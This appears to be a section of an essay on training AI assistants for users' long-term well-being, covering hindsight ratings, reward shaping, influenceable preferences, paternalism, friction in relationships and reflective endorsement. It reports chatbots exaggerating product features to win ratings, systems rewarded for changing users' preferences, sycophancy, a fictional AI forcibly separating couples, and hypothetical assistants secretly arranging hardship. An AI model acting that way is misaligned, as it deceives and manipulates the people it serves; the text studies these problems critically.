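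A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict, from the first part of a conversation, how it will eventually turn out. Its predictions then provide feedback at every turn. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that such models are hard to train, partly because users behave so differently from one another. *CollabLLM* (2025) avoids waiting for the real outcome by having a simulated user continue the conversation from a given answer, then scoring the answer by how the simulated conversations go. In a study with 201 judges, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. But its benchmark consisted of tasks such as writing a document, which leave a finished product to assess. Simulation would be a much weaker guide to how an answer affects a woman's relationship with her boyfriend.

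The slowest method is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes and prefer those that led to less regret or greater clarity. It requires waiting for those outcomes, but it avoids having to work out which answer helped or did harm.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on shopping advice. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. A language model simulated the raters in training. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features that were hidden from them.

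| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a chatbot can raise its immediate rating by making the buyer too optimistic, for instance by claiming a resolution that the television doesn't have. The model that simulates the result isn't given the sales talk, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

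This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward bad advice and that later ratings can correct it, but it only partly applies to relationships. Liang and colleagues told the shoppers what they needed, and they could check whether a television had 8K resolution. After ten evenings of advice about a partner, there is no comparable fact to reveal. Even if he leaves her, that doesn't show the comfort was bad for her.

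### What reward shaping can and cannot do

Even if a company has a reliable verdict on how the ten evenings turned out, it has only one number for ten answers, which is very little to learn from. A standard remedy in reinforcement learning is reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way for apparent progress, but it backfires when done carelessly. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. To speed up learning, the programmer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point together, so the best plan is to go round in circles forever. Two researchers had seen this happen in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

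A well-being mode could fail in the same way. If it gets a reward whenever the user calms down and no penalty when she gets upset, it gets the most reward when she becomes upset and then calms down every evening.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state of affairs s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is typically an estimate of how promising that state is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the ordinary reward r becomes

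$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Progress earns points, and sliding back loses the same points again. For the bicycle, a step forward and a step back now cost 2 points in total, as they did before the programmer interfered.

It is easiest to see why this is safe when γ = 1 and the conversation ends after ten evenings. The bonuses then add up to

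$$\sum_{t=0}^{9}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_{10})-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The method requires the final potential to be zero, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on where the user started and not on anything the assistant did. Every way of behaving gets the same total bonus, and the best one stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original rewards, no other kind of bonus comes with this guarantee unless one knows more about the task.

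The same guarantee prevents shaping from improving the goal. If r rewards flattery, a good potential will help the model learn flattery faster. Anderson and colleagues accept this and write that someone has to specify the long-term objective before shaping can be useful.

### How much should the outcome count?

The reassurance case shows what specifying the objective involves. All the numbers here are invented. Over ten evenings, an assistant that comforts the woman earns 0.9 points of approval an evening, and one that challenges her earns 0.5. Comfort ends badly, at −8, because she has put off an honest talk and become more anxious. Challenge ends at +3. If the designer multiplies the outcome by a weight w and adds it to the approval, the totals are

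$$\text{comfort} = 9 - 8w \qquad\qquad \text{challenge} = 5 + 3w$$

Challenge wins when 5 + 3w is greater than 9 − 8w, which means when w is greater than 4/11, or about 0.36.

| Weight on the outcome | Comfort | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (approval only) | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 4/11 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Shaping doesn't change this threshold. Suppose the potential is the predicted outcome, which is −2 on the first evening. A comforting answer that lowers the prediction to −3 now earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while a challenging answer that raises it to −1 earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The model gets useful feedback on the first evening instead of the tenth. But by the end, shaping has added the same 2 points to both totals, so at a weight of 0.2, comforting still scores 1.8 points higher.

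The answer therefore depends on w, which no experiment can measure. A study could measure how often comfort leads to a lost relationship or a worse month, but not how many pleasant evenings would make up for a worse month. A hedonist will count the evenings as real goods because the woman did feel better, while someone whose objective list of goods includes honesty between partners may hardly count them at all.

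The outcome scores also involve judgement. If a company thinks the comforted woman ends at −2 instead of −8, the threshold for w rises from 4/11 to 4/5. The threshold also depends on how often she asks, because approval adds up every evening while the outcome counts once. Over a hundred evenings with the same two endings, w would have to exceed 40/11 (about 3.6) for challenging her to score higher than comforting her. A designer who set w to 1 because it looked reasonable for short conversations would have trained an assistant that comforts its most frequent users.

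Anderson and colleagues would let the weights vary with the context and the role the user picks. A concierge could use 0.2 and a coach 1, so the user would in effect choose the weight by choosing the role. They would also set limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation, which no amount of approval could offset. A limit on unjustified agreement would rule out "he surely still loves you" at any weight. Both ideas seem right to me as engineering, but the company still decides what a coach counts as a good ending.

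### Longer horizons can reward changing the user

Scoring the ending has a further problem, because the woman who scores it has spent ten evenings with the assistant, which may have changed what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea, so the first dose of conspiracy content scores −100. After that he likes it, and every further dose scores +100. A system that plans one step ahead leaves him alone. Over two steps the gain cancels the loss, and over three or more, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone.

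In another example, a longer horizon helps by stopping a system from using clickbait, which gets an immediate click but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon removes some incentives to manipulate people and creates others.

This matters for the plan to prefer conversations that end in less regret. An assistant can reduce the woman's regret by helping her sort things out with her partner, or by gradually persuading her that she never needed much from a partner anyway. Both would score well if she rated the conversations afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, including her first ones, her last ones and those she has at each moment. All eight have flaws. Some reward influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that the system may do best by doing nothing.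 Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count. A well-being mode should probably use several measures, including some that the assistant cannot improve by changing the user's mind.

### Positive alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much wider programme, in which AI systems stay safe and also actively support human flourishing, in ways that differ between cultures and that users help to define. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare current safety work to the psychology of the last century, which studied illness and had little to offer on what makes a life go well. A model trained only to avoid harm can still be shallow and flattering.

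Anderson and colleagues ask for one mode, but Laukkonen and colleagues would change every stage of development, from choosing training texts to designing the assistant's memory of its user's goals. They too want training data that covers very long interactions, so that a model can put a user's stated long-term goal ahead of a passing preference when the two conflict. Since flourishing takes years to observe, they suggest early signs, such as whether a user feels more competent and more connected to others, or whether she can later do alone what she first did with help. For the woman in the reassurance case, that last sign might be getting through an uncertain evening without opening the app. This is a good measure because, unlike retention, it counts less use as a success.

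They answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The distinction is clear enough for a mode that a user switches on. It is harder to apply to the earlier stages of their programme, because the choice of training texts affects every product built on the model and no user can opt out of it. They want base models that communities can adapt to their own values, with many centres of oversight, which would reduce this problem without removing it. They leave open when a system may resist someone's wishes for the sake of goals that person has only implied. Denton and colleagues also raise the question of paternalism without settling it.

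### Objections and replies

Anderson and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that ordinary preference training is the right default, because most people want a pleasant, usable assistant and will resent one that meddles. They reply that they are not asking anyone to replace the default. That is a fair answer, but it limits what the proposal can achieve. Someone who doesn't think she has a problem is unlikely to look for a coach, and the people with the strongest habits may be the last to opt in.

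Critics also doubt that companies can measure long-term well-being without prying into people's lives. Follow-up surveys are sparse and noisy, and a company that wants better data has a reason to watch its users more closely. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is difficult. They want follow-ups to be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and they would use the results to evaluate models before using them for training. The surveys could start with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits that. This justifies trying, though voluntary surveys are biased too, because a user who left the coach in annoyance will probably not fill in its questionnaire three months later.

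A more practical objection is that companies could get most of the benefit through product design, with reminders, role menus and better instructions to the model, without changing its training. Anderson and colleagues think that a model trained for approval will keep working against such additions, and that later updates may erode them. A company could test this prediction by giving the same coaching instructions to two models, only one of them trained for long-term outcomes, and following each model's users for some months. If both groups did equally well, product design would be the better choice, since it is cheaper and easier to reverse.

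The remaining objection is that any attempt to optimise for well-being imposes contested values on people. Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing choice, reversibility and transparency. They concede that these safeguards don't remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and the way options are framed can still steer people, and they want audits of those as well.

### Does opting in remove the paternalism?

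On Dworkin's analysis, paternalism requires acting without the person's consent, so a coach the user has chosen does not seem paternalistic. How much the user has consented to depends on what she knew. A woman who picks "coach" has agreed to hear disagreement, but not obviously to a weight of 1 on outcomes, or to a company's view that a frank talk with her partner counts as a good ending. Anderson and colleagues would have providers disclose what each mode optimises for, and how well she can consent depends on how well they disclose it.

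Consent also gets more complicated over time. People often bind their future selves because they expect to be weak later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which penalise breaking the commitment, from hard ones, which remove the option. Software that limits a person's own screen time comes in both kinds, and *SwitchTube* (2026) describes the trade-off between them. If the limit is too easy to override, it may not work, and if it is too strict, people get frustrated and may abandon the tool. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that users who had chosen a regimen for changing their behaviour weakened it over time, while expecting to strengthen it again very soon.

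In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. Under the rules Anderson and colleagues propose, the assistant would order the food, because the user can always override it. This keeps the assistant from acting against her present will, but it also means that her earlier instruction holds only while she still agrees with it, and she gave it because she expected to stop agreeing.

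If the assistant refuses instead, it can say that it is following her own orders. Whether that is enough depends on what has changed since she gave them. Suppose that Ana, still sober at eight in the evening, had handed Ben her phone and asked him to keep it until breakfast, whatever she said. If she demands it back at two in the morning, she is doing what she foresaw, and Ben has a much better defence for keeping it than if he had taken it himself. If she gets a message at two that her mother is in hospital, he should return the phone, because she never meant her instruction to cover that. And if she had asked him to keep it for a year, and calmly wanted it back after a week, his refusal would be very close to hard paternalism. Ana's earlier instructions have no general authority over what she wants now. Her instruction had a special claim for one night because she could think more clearly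 when she gave it than she would later that night.

A well-being mode could allow commitments of this kind if they were specific, short and the user's own idea. The woman might tell the coach on Sunday not to guess at her partner's feelings until Friday, and choose a rule that any cancellation takes effect the next morning. If she asked on Tuesday night, the coach would decline to guess, remind her of the arrangement, and still talk to her about anything else, including news that changes the situation. If she cancelled and still wanted the rule gone on Wednesday morning, it would end. She could also open another app on Tuesday and get reassurance there in a minute, so in practice even a strict refusal would be a soft commitment device.

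## The case for keeping or adding friction and hardship

A coaching mode would challenge the woman in the reassurance case because its designers expect her to be better off later. Others make the stronger claim that difficulty is part of what makes relationships good. On this view, a couple who had to learn to live with each other's habits have something that a perfectly matched couple lack. If they are right, an AI system that removes friction (resistance, delay, disagreement or effort) can harm people who are delighted with it, and asking them how satisfied they are won't reveal the harm.

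The claim that relationships need friction can support four quite different policies for an AI system:

- Leaving friction between people alone. An assistant might suggest that a man write the apology to his wife himself.
- Making an AI companion less accommodating. It might tell its user that she was unfair to a friend.
- Altering people's desires with nudges, so that they frustrate each other less.
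- Arranging hardship in secret. An assistant might hold back a harmless message for a day so that its user learns to wait.

The list runs from the least interference to the most. An argument for a mild form, such as letting a man write his own apology, may do nothing to justify a stronger one, such as holding back his messages.

### Yudkowsky on tailored partners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known version of the argument long before companion apps existed. His *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) starts from a chat-channel joke that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a big improvement for most of humanity. He treats this as a minimum standard, since a grand vision of the future that is less fun than the volcano lair isn't worth pursuing. But he objects to the catgirls, artificial lovers with no feelings of their own. He sets aside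 conscious made-to-order partners because creating people for that purpose raises other problems.

Yudkowsky thinks love may be the most complicated thing that people enjoy. It partly resembles being kind to friends, negotiating with allies and outsmarting enemies, and sympathy ties each lover's feelings to the other's. Someone who replaces a human lover with a program keeps the pleasure but no longer has to deal with another mind. Yudkowsky says this makes life "simpler", as losing the capacity for boredom or sympathy would. He fears that human existence could become sterile if people lost even one major value.

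He cares about complicated fun, not complexity in general. A divorce fought through lawyers is very complicated, but that doesn't make it worth protecting. Friction matters to him because it comes with loving someone who has a mind of their own. A hedonist can reply that simple pleasures may be just as great, but an objective-list theorist who values entanglement with other people can accept the argument.

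The argument also depends on what the artificial lover replaces. If a widower talks to a companion app instead of watching television, the app hasn't made his life any simpler.

Yudkowsky defends only some friction. He thinks that men and women on average want different things from each other, such as how often to have sex, and that much of the resulting misery does nobody any good. He would bet that "a few psychological nudges" to behaviour or desire in both sexes could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population, and that people would still be loving someone who isn't tailored to them. The 90% is a guess. He also uses "nudge" more loosely than Thaler and Sunstein, whose nudges change how options are presented, such as the layout of a cafeteria, but not what people want. His could include raising or lowering someone's sex drive, which is value-shaping.

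One reader complained in the comments that Yudkowsky accepts changes to the brain when he likes their purpose, yet was horrified when a friend proposed modifying his own brain so that he would never get bored with catgirls. Another reader replied that learning a skill also changes the brain, and that Yudkowsky's nudges seem closer to learning than to a lobotomy. That may be true, but it doesn't settle who chooses the changes. Yudkowsky imagines men's and women's wishes negotiating with each other. Men would become better at understanding women, and in return the gap in sex drive would close more by raising women's than by lowering men's. Some women might well reject that deal, which is a problem for any designer who wants to remove only the needless frustration.

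He ends by admitting he can't show that his wish for humankind to stay together should bind people who don't share it. Some people clearly don't share that wish. A commenter on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone with access to superintelligent AI would spend long with today's humans when they could have "people made bespoke for them".

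Yudkowsky's argument is a reason for designers to leave friction between people alone, and for him to warn anyone tempted by a tailored partner, but it doesn't entitle anyone to overrule the person tempted. His story about a friend fits this limit, perhaps better than he intended. The friend said he wanted to spend a million years with catgirls, Yudkowsky told him he would get bored, and two years later the friend had changed his mind without anybody adjusting his desires.

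### A utopia imposed on everyone

Yudkowsky also wrote a short story about tailored partners. Stephen Grass wakes up beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. His body is younger and his wedding ring is gone. A withered figure tells him that it is an AI whose maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including one against tampering with human minds. It has worked out that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless their minds are altered, so it has moved the men to Mars and the women to another distant place, and created ideal partners for both.

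Stephen protests that he is married. The AI replies that it can predict all his arguments. It says it knows people would have programmed it differently if they had understood the consequences, but its maker didn't program it to care. It expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week. Nearly 90% of people have already asked for its death, and one of the precautions shuts it down at 90%. It vanishes, but the new arrangements stay in place, and Stephen walks out and vomits on the grass of Mars.

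Yudkowsky considers the story's outcome a failure because the AI pursues happiness and ignores nearly everything else people care about, such as Stephen's promises to his wife and his right to decide about his own marriage. The AI also avoids the trouble between men and women, which Yudkowsky would like someone to solve. But it can't use the remedy he recommends, nudging people's desires, because the precaution against tampering with minds would rule that out.

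So many readers defended this world that Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. Some said there was nothing horrific about people being happier. One argued that if Stephen and his wife, Helen, really cared about each other's happiness, they would come to accept the separation, though they might still grieve. Yudkowsky suspected that the defenders were being contrarian, but he also considered that he might have ranked this world low only because he had better ones in mind.

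Someone could object to both the use of force in the story and the tailored partners. One reader separated the two by imagining that the AI breaks up every couple and matches people with other humans who suit them better. That would be about as terrible for Stephen, so much of the horror seems to come from the force. In the opposite variation, the AI moves nobody and introduces a made-to-order partner to anyone who asks. The partners in the story are conscious and could love people back, so the objection to lovers without feelings would not apply. Many readers would probably find this version odd or a little sad, but not an atrocity.

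The story therefore gives weak support for friction and much better support for not imposing a plan for happiness on people who reject it. Stephen would be right to react the same way to an AI that put every contented couple through a crisis to deepen their love.

### What other people's resistance does

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends friction in her *Science* commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026). In a conversation published by Harvard Gazette, she gives the example of a friend who tells you to get out of bed, or that you did something wrong and need to apologise. She says people dislike hearing this, but it is how they grow socially and morally.

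Chatbots seem less likely to provide such correction. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that chatbots are 49% more likely than humans to affirm the existing view of a person asking for advice. Myra Cheng, whose research on flattering chatbots is described in Stanford (2026), worries that people will lose the skill of handling uncomfortable situations because AI makes it easy to avoid friction with others.

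A hedonist could accept this version of the argument, because someone who learns to apologise will probably have happier friendships. But this version makes the value of friction depend on its results, so experiments could show that a particular kind of pushback doesn't help.

Perry has also studied why people value empathy. In her experiments, people valued identical responses more when they believed a human had written them rather than ChatGPT. She attributes this to what empathy signals. People have limited time and emotional energy, so if somebody spends some of it on you, you may be able to count on them later.

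The finding supports keeping some friction between people, but it gives no reason to make a chatbot difficult. What matters is the effort of the person giving sympathy, and a companion app that made its user work harder for kind words would demand more effort from her and none from the software. If an assistant writes a man's apology, his wife may think he put effort into it when he didn't. An assistant that suggests he find his own words is partly protecting her, and to that extent it isn't being paternalistic toward him.

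Relationship researchers Marigold and Logel looked at what is missing from a companion that never resists. Marigold created a "boyfriend" called Nate on Replika and chatted with it for a few weeks. Nate replied enthusiastically when she was going out for ice cream with a friend, brought up the outing later, and took her side against a difficult colleague. It never changed the subject or talked about itself. Marigold and Logel found that it met some needs better than people often do, since human partners get distracted or offer advice when someone only wants understanding.

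They thought that Nate also lacked other things that make a relationship fulfilling: Marigold couldn't look after him, she didn't risk rejection because the app won't reject a paying customer, and she didn't hear honest opinions that she might have needed. A few weeks with one app can't show that these gaps harm anyone, especially since Marigold had a husband at home. A company could fill one gap by training Nate to disagree, but it can't easily give him needs that Marigold could meet, or make his affection the choice of someone who is free to leave.

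### Antagonism by design

*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) defines its subject broadly, as systems that oppose, criticise, interrupt or even insult their users. It suggests that some people could gain resilience, catharsis or better ideas from them.

The researchers tried such systems on themselves first. When one of them described a personal difficulty, the model answered, roughly, that there were better things to do than think about this. The researcher put down the phone and did something else. An unmodified GPT-4 had responded with sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher engaged but didn't relieve their distress. Another researcher found that a system called Debbie Downer, which harshly criticises any idea, improved their brainstorming, and kept using it at work. But harsh systems can also give bad advice. A Llama 2 model told one of the researchers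 that quitting smoking was a stupid idea and that they probably weren't serious about it.

In a two-hour workshop, 17 participants invented further products. Holmes.ai would confront people who were about to make a poor decision, such as spending too much on food delivery. The Coming-Out Assistant would let young LGBTQ+ people practise for hostile reactions. Participants repeatedly had to consider what counts as good for the user, and when stopping a bad habit becomes stopping someone from enjoying life. The Coming-Out Assistant largely avoids this question because its users already know what they want to prepare for, whereas Holmes.ai would have to judge whether ordering a particular dinner is a mistake.

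Cai and colleagues say users should opt in after a thorough briefing, be able to stop at any moment, and have a chance to talk the experience through afterwards. The system should also stay within what users agreed to, so it shouldn't attack the identity of someone who agreed only to harsh criticism of her ideas.

They also suggest that the benefits may come from the user being in control, as in psychodrama, a form of therapy in which patients consent to having others act out situations from their lives. If they are right, people will not get these benefits from antagonism imposed without their consent. So their own case for adding hardship includes a reason not to do it in secret.

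The workshop produced ideas but tested none of them, so it is unknown whether any of this works. Most of the participants were already enthusiastic about new technology. Cai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to be as antagonistic as possible about a draft of their paper, and its output included criticism of the lack of evidence and the thin treatment of ethics. They felt defensive at first and then revised the paper. The antagonism was useful, but they had asked for it and could judge whether the criticism was fair.

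### Praising friction from outside

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader asked whether a lover without feelings or involuntary celibacy was worse for people who lose out in dating. Someone replied that celibacy might be worse but both were pretty bad. A third commenter retorted that only somebody doing well in the dating market would find the difference so small.

The retort points to a likely bias in the case for friction, though it doesn't refute it. People who praise the difficulties of love usually have close relationships themselves. For someone who has nobody, an undemanding AI companion may not replace any human company. Perry agrees that comfort in the moment is good for people with no one to turn to, but adds that nobody knows the long-term effects of such relationships.

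People can also mistake a familiar hardship for an essential one. Another commenter asked whether someone in the early days of agriculture had feared the grain silo because eating stored grain didn't take the honest work of gathering and tracking. Cheap food did change human life, as the commenter said, but very few people would now choose to go back.

Encouraging people to accept friction is most dangerous when the friction is mistreatment. A woman whose boyfriend humiliates her might ask an assistant about their quarrels. If the assistant treats quarrels as opportunities for growth, it may encourage her to stay. It has only her side of the story and may be unable to tell ordinary conflict from abuse. Even an assistant that leaves friction alone therefore has to let users decide which difficulties are worth having.

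Defenders of chatbot romance argue that an easy relationship with a chatbot can improve relationships with people. Someone may stay with an abusive partner because the alternative is being completely alone, and a chatbot's company might make it easier to leave. Loneliness also makes some people desperate, which puts off the people they meet. The defenders compare emotional needs to hunger. A starving person thinks only about food, while someone who has eaten can wait. Similarly, someone whose emotional needs are met can be patient when a friend is too tired to listen. One man reported that unconditional support from a chatbot girlfriend had made him want to support his wife in the same way.

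If these effects are common, people who value close ties between people should welcome some frictionless companions, because using them would lead to more such ties. So far the support is mostly anecdotes and plausible psychology. The comparison with hunger fits the finding that chatbots relieve loneliness for the evening but not for the next day, just as a meal relieves hunger only for a while. But the comparison assumes that people can tell when a need remains unmet, and those who sincerely believe that a flattering chatbot is good for them have little reason to look for anyone else. One defender became more pessimistic after seeing how many users raved about a flattering version of GPT-4o.

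A different reply is that artificial companions don't have to be easy. A commenter under *Interpersonal Entanglement* pointed out that a chess computer has no feelings and still plays to win. The best player in the world might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. Similarly, a company that understood what was good for its users could build a companion that challenged them more than a human partner would.

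This is a strong answer to the charge that artificial partners make life simpler, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's point about sympathy, because a chess player can enjoy a brilliant move without wondering how the computer feels, while lovers usually care how the other person feels. Yudkowsky replied that someone who loves a companion that has no feelings must deceive himself about it, stop valuing real sympathy, or miss out on sympathy. Another reader added that however good the computer is, you still miss the chance to play chess with your friends.

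### Whether arranged hardship survives disclosure

In the same reply, Yudkowsky wrote that knowing the people around you aren't real has to change either your feelings or your values. A similar test for arranged hardship is whether it still has its intended effect once the person knows that someone arranged it.

Suppose a couple lets an AI assistant run their shared calendar, and it secretly double-books some of their weekends so that they have to negotiate. After three months they have become good at compromising and are proud of how they handled so much bad luck. When they find out what the assistant did, they keep the skill, but their pride will probably turn into embarrassment or anger. The next time two plans clash, they may blame the assistant instead of negotiating.

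Hardship that works as practice generally still works when people know its purpose. Lifting weights builds muscle even though people know why the weights are heavy, and a teenager can rehearse a hostile conversation with a system that she knows is playing a part. Honest criticism can also remain valid when the user knows why the system offers it. If she owes her friend an apology, she still owes it after learning that a company trained the model to point such things out, though she may want to know whether the model tells everyone the same thing.

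Hardship fails the test when its value lies in what it reveals about someone else. Imagine that Replika programmed a companion, Nate, to threaten to leave his user twice a year so that she would experience the risk of losing him. As long as she believed him, she would feel that he had chosen her when he stayed. Once she knew the threats were scheduled, she could learn nothing about his affection from his staying, and she would have good reason to resent having been frightened.

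Exercises that depend on surprise don't require a secret policy. Employees know that their office holds fire drills, even if nobody tells them the date. A user could likewise agree to unannounced challenges and learn afterwards which ones the system had arranged, much as Cai and colleagues recommend a briefing beforehand and a conversation afterwards. But if a hardship works only when users mistake it for bad luck, the company can't announce the policy without defeating its purpose. If the policy leaks, even users who never had an arranged hardship will have a reason to suspect every lost message.

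An AI system that intends to nudge a person's desires needs to tell her before it begins, while she still has her old values, because the nudge itself may cause her to approve of it afterwards.

Passing the test isn't enough to make a hardship acceptable, since a bully who announces his plans also passes. The person must also agree to the hardship. Some defenders of value-shaping prefer a different condition, that the person would endorse the hardship on reflection.

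### What the assistant should do in the reassurance case

The woman's discomfort about her partner's late replies gives her a reason to talk to him about them. Every evening the assistant relieves just enough of it for her to put off the conversation. Her partner doesn't find out that she minds, so he can't explain himself or change. A defender of friction would count this as a loss for both of them, even if she is happy with the routine.

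An assistant that left this friction alone would suggest that she ask him, as an anti-paternalist assistant might. If she wanted help with what to say, it might first ask what she would like him to understand, but it wouldn't offer to handle the conversation for her. If she still insisted on a finished message, the case for friction wouldn't justify refusing, for the reason Yudkowsky admits. And if she mentioned that he mocks or threatens her, the assistant should stop treating the difficulty as worth keeping.

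A less accommodating companion could tell her that she is being unfair to a man who may just be at work. That could be useful if she chose a companion that argues with her. If she didn't, it might only give an anxious person another relationship to worry about, and none of the arguments for friction shows that she should have to accept that.

The assistant could also try to reduce her wish for certainty by praising independence a little more each evening. Yudkowsky might count her worry among the needless frustrations, but the assistant can't tell whether it is needless without knowing whether her partner is losing interest. If he is, the assistant would be teaching her not to mind something she has good reason to mind.

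The assistant could secretly add hardship by taking slightly longer to answer every evening, so that she got used to waiting. If she found out, she would have its late replies to interpret as well as the ones she already had. She could do much the same exercise openly by asking the assistant to wait twenty minutes before answering, then an hour, and seeing whether the wait becomes easier to bear.

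## The case for influence a person would endorse on reflection

A woman who asks her AI assistant to make her wait for an answer wants the answer now, but she also wants to become someone who can do without it. On one view, an AI system may influence a person in the ways she would approve of after understanding them and thinking them over. This approval is called reflective endorsement. The view is a middle position between leaving users alone and steering them towards a company's idea of a good life.

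An anti-paternalist assistant would wait for the woman to say that she wants to break her habit. An assistant guided by what people would endorse on reflection could act earlier, on a reasonable guess that she would want to, as long as it dropped the guess if she rejected it. This approach also seems to offer a way to distinguish harmful influence from the ordinary influence of parents, friends and novels, which anti-paternalists have trouble doing.

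### Wanting, and wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have wishes about their own desires. In *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, Levine gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie while wishing that one didn't. Wanting the cookie is a first-order desire, and wishing not to want it is a second-order desire.

A person can have a second-order desire, a desire to have some other desire, without wanting to act on that other desire. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for a drug to learn what it is like, without wanting the craving to make him take any. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider explains that a person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and that someone who wants a particular desire to be her will has a second-order volition.

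Frankfurt's best-known case is an addict who takes a drug and hates wanting it. He can meaningfully complain that "a force other than his own" moves him, a phrase Pomona College's course notes quote from the essay. Another addict is delighted with his addiction. Frankfurt also described the "wanton", who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins.

The woman in the reassurance case could resemble any of these three. If she asks every evening and wishes she could stop, comforting her feeds a desire she doesn't want to have. If she has thought about the habit and likes it, she resembles the contented addict, though her habit may be harmless. Most likely she has never thought about it, so she has no second-order volition for an assistant to respect, and the assistant has to guess what she would want if she did think about it. This goes well beyond Frankfurt, who was writing about wishes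 people actually have.

He also thought that people can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that the match between what moves them and what they want to move them is not their own doing. An assistant that quietly cured the woman of her habit would give her the desires she wanted, but she might still feel this lack if she found out.

Critics asked why second-order desires should have any special authority. If a desire needs approval from a higher one, the higher one seems to need approval too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. The later answer stops the regress but is awkward to apply to AI companions, because a companion that patiently flatters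 a person may be very good at removing her restlessness.

*Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a more useful account. An autonomous person doesn't need to be the ultimate source of her desires, but she must be able to assess them critically. Manipulation, psychological disorder and social conditioning can interfere with that ability. So a novel may change what the woman wants from love without making her less autonomous, as long as she can still ask whether the novel was right.

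This test does not limit what people may endorse. Someone could reflect carefully and decide to have few friends, or to let somebody else run her life. An objective-list theorist may think she is making a mistake, but under this test she is entitled to make that choice.

### How Anthropic applies it

Anthropic uses a version of this test in what it calls the constitution for its AI assistant, Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company published the document on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training to produce synthetic data and rank answers.

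*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider what a user asks for, the goals behind it, her unstated standards, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her well-being. It also asks Claude to give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

Under the endorsement test, users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude can simply write it. But someone who has said they want to become a better programmer may not endorse Claude doing all the work for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares whether they have other good sources of support.

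Askell and colleagues generally prefer this kind of judgement to strict rules, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against relationships that undermine a user's desire for human ones. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might generalise from the rule and come to care more about covering itself than about the person. They base this on their current understanding of training, which is weaker evidence than an experimental finding.

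Anthropic tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life, to avoid imposing one idea of a good life on everybody. People tend to see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as real care.

The items on this list conflict in difficult cases, though few users would object to any of them. Telling the woman that her nightly question has become an unhealthy pattern could support her growth or be moralising, and she and her best friend might disagree about which. Families and cultures also differ in how much interference they expect from someone who cares, so the appeal to shared wisdom probably settles less than Anthropic hopes.

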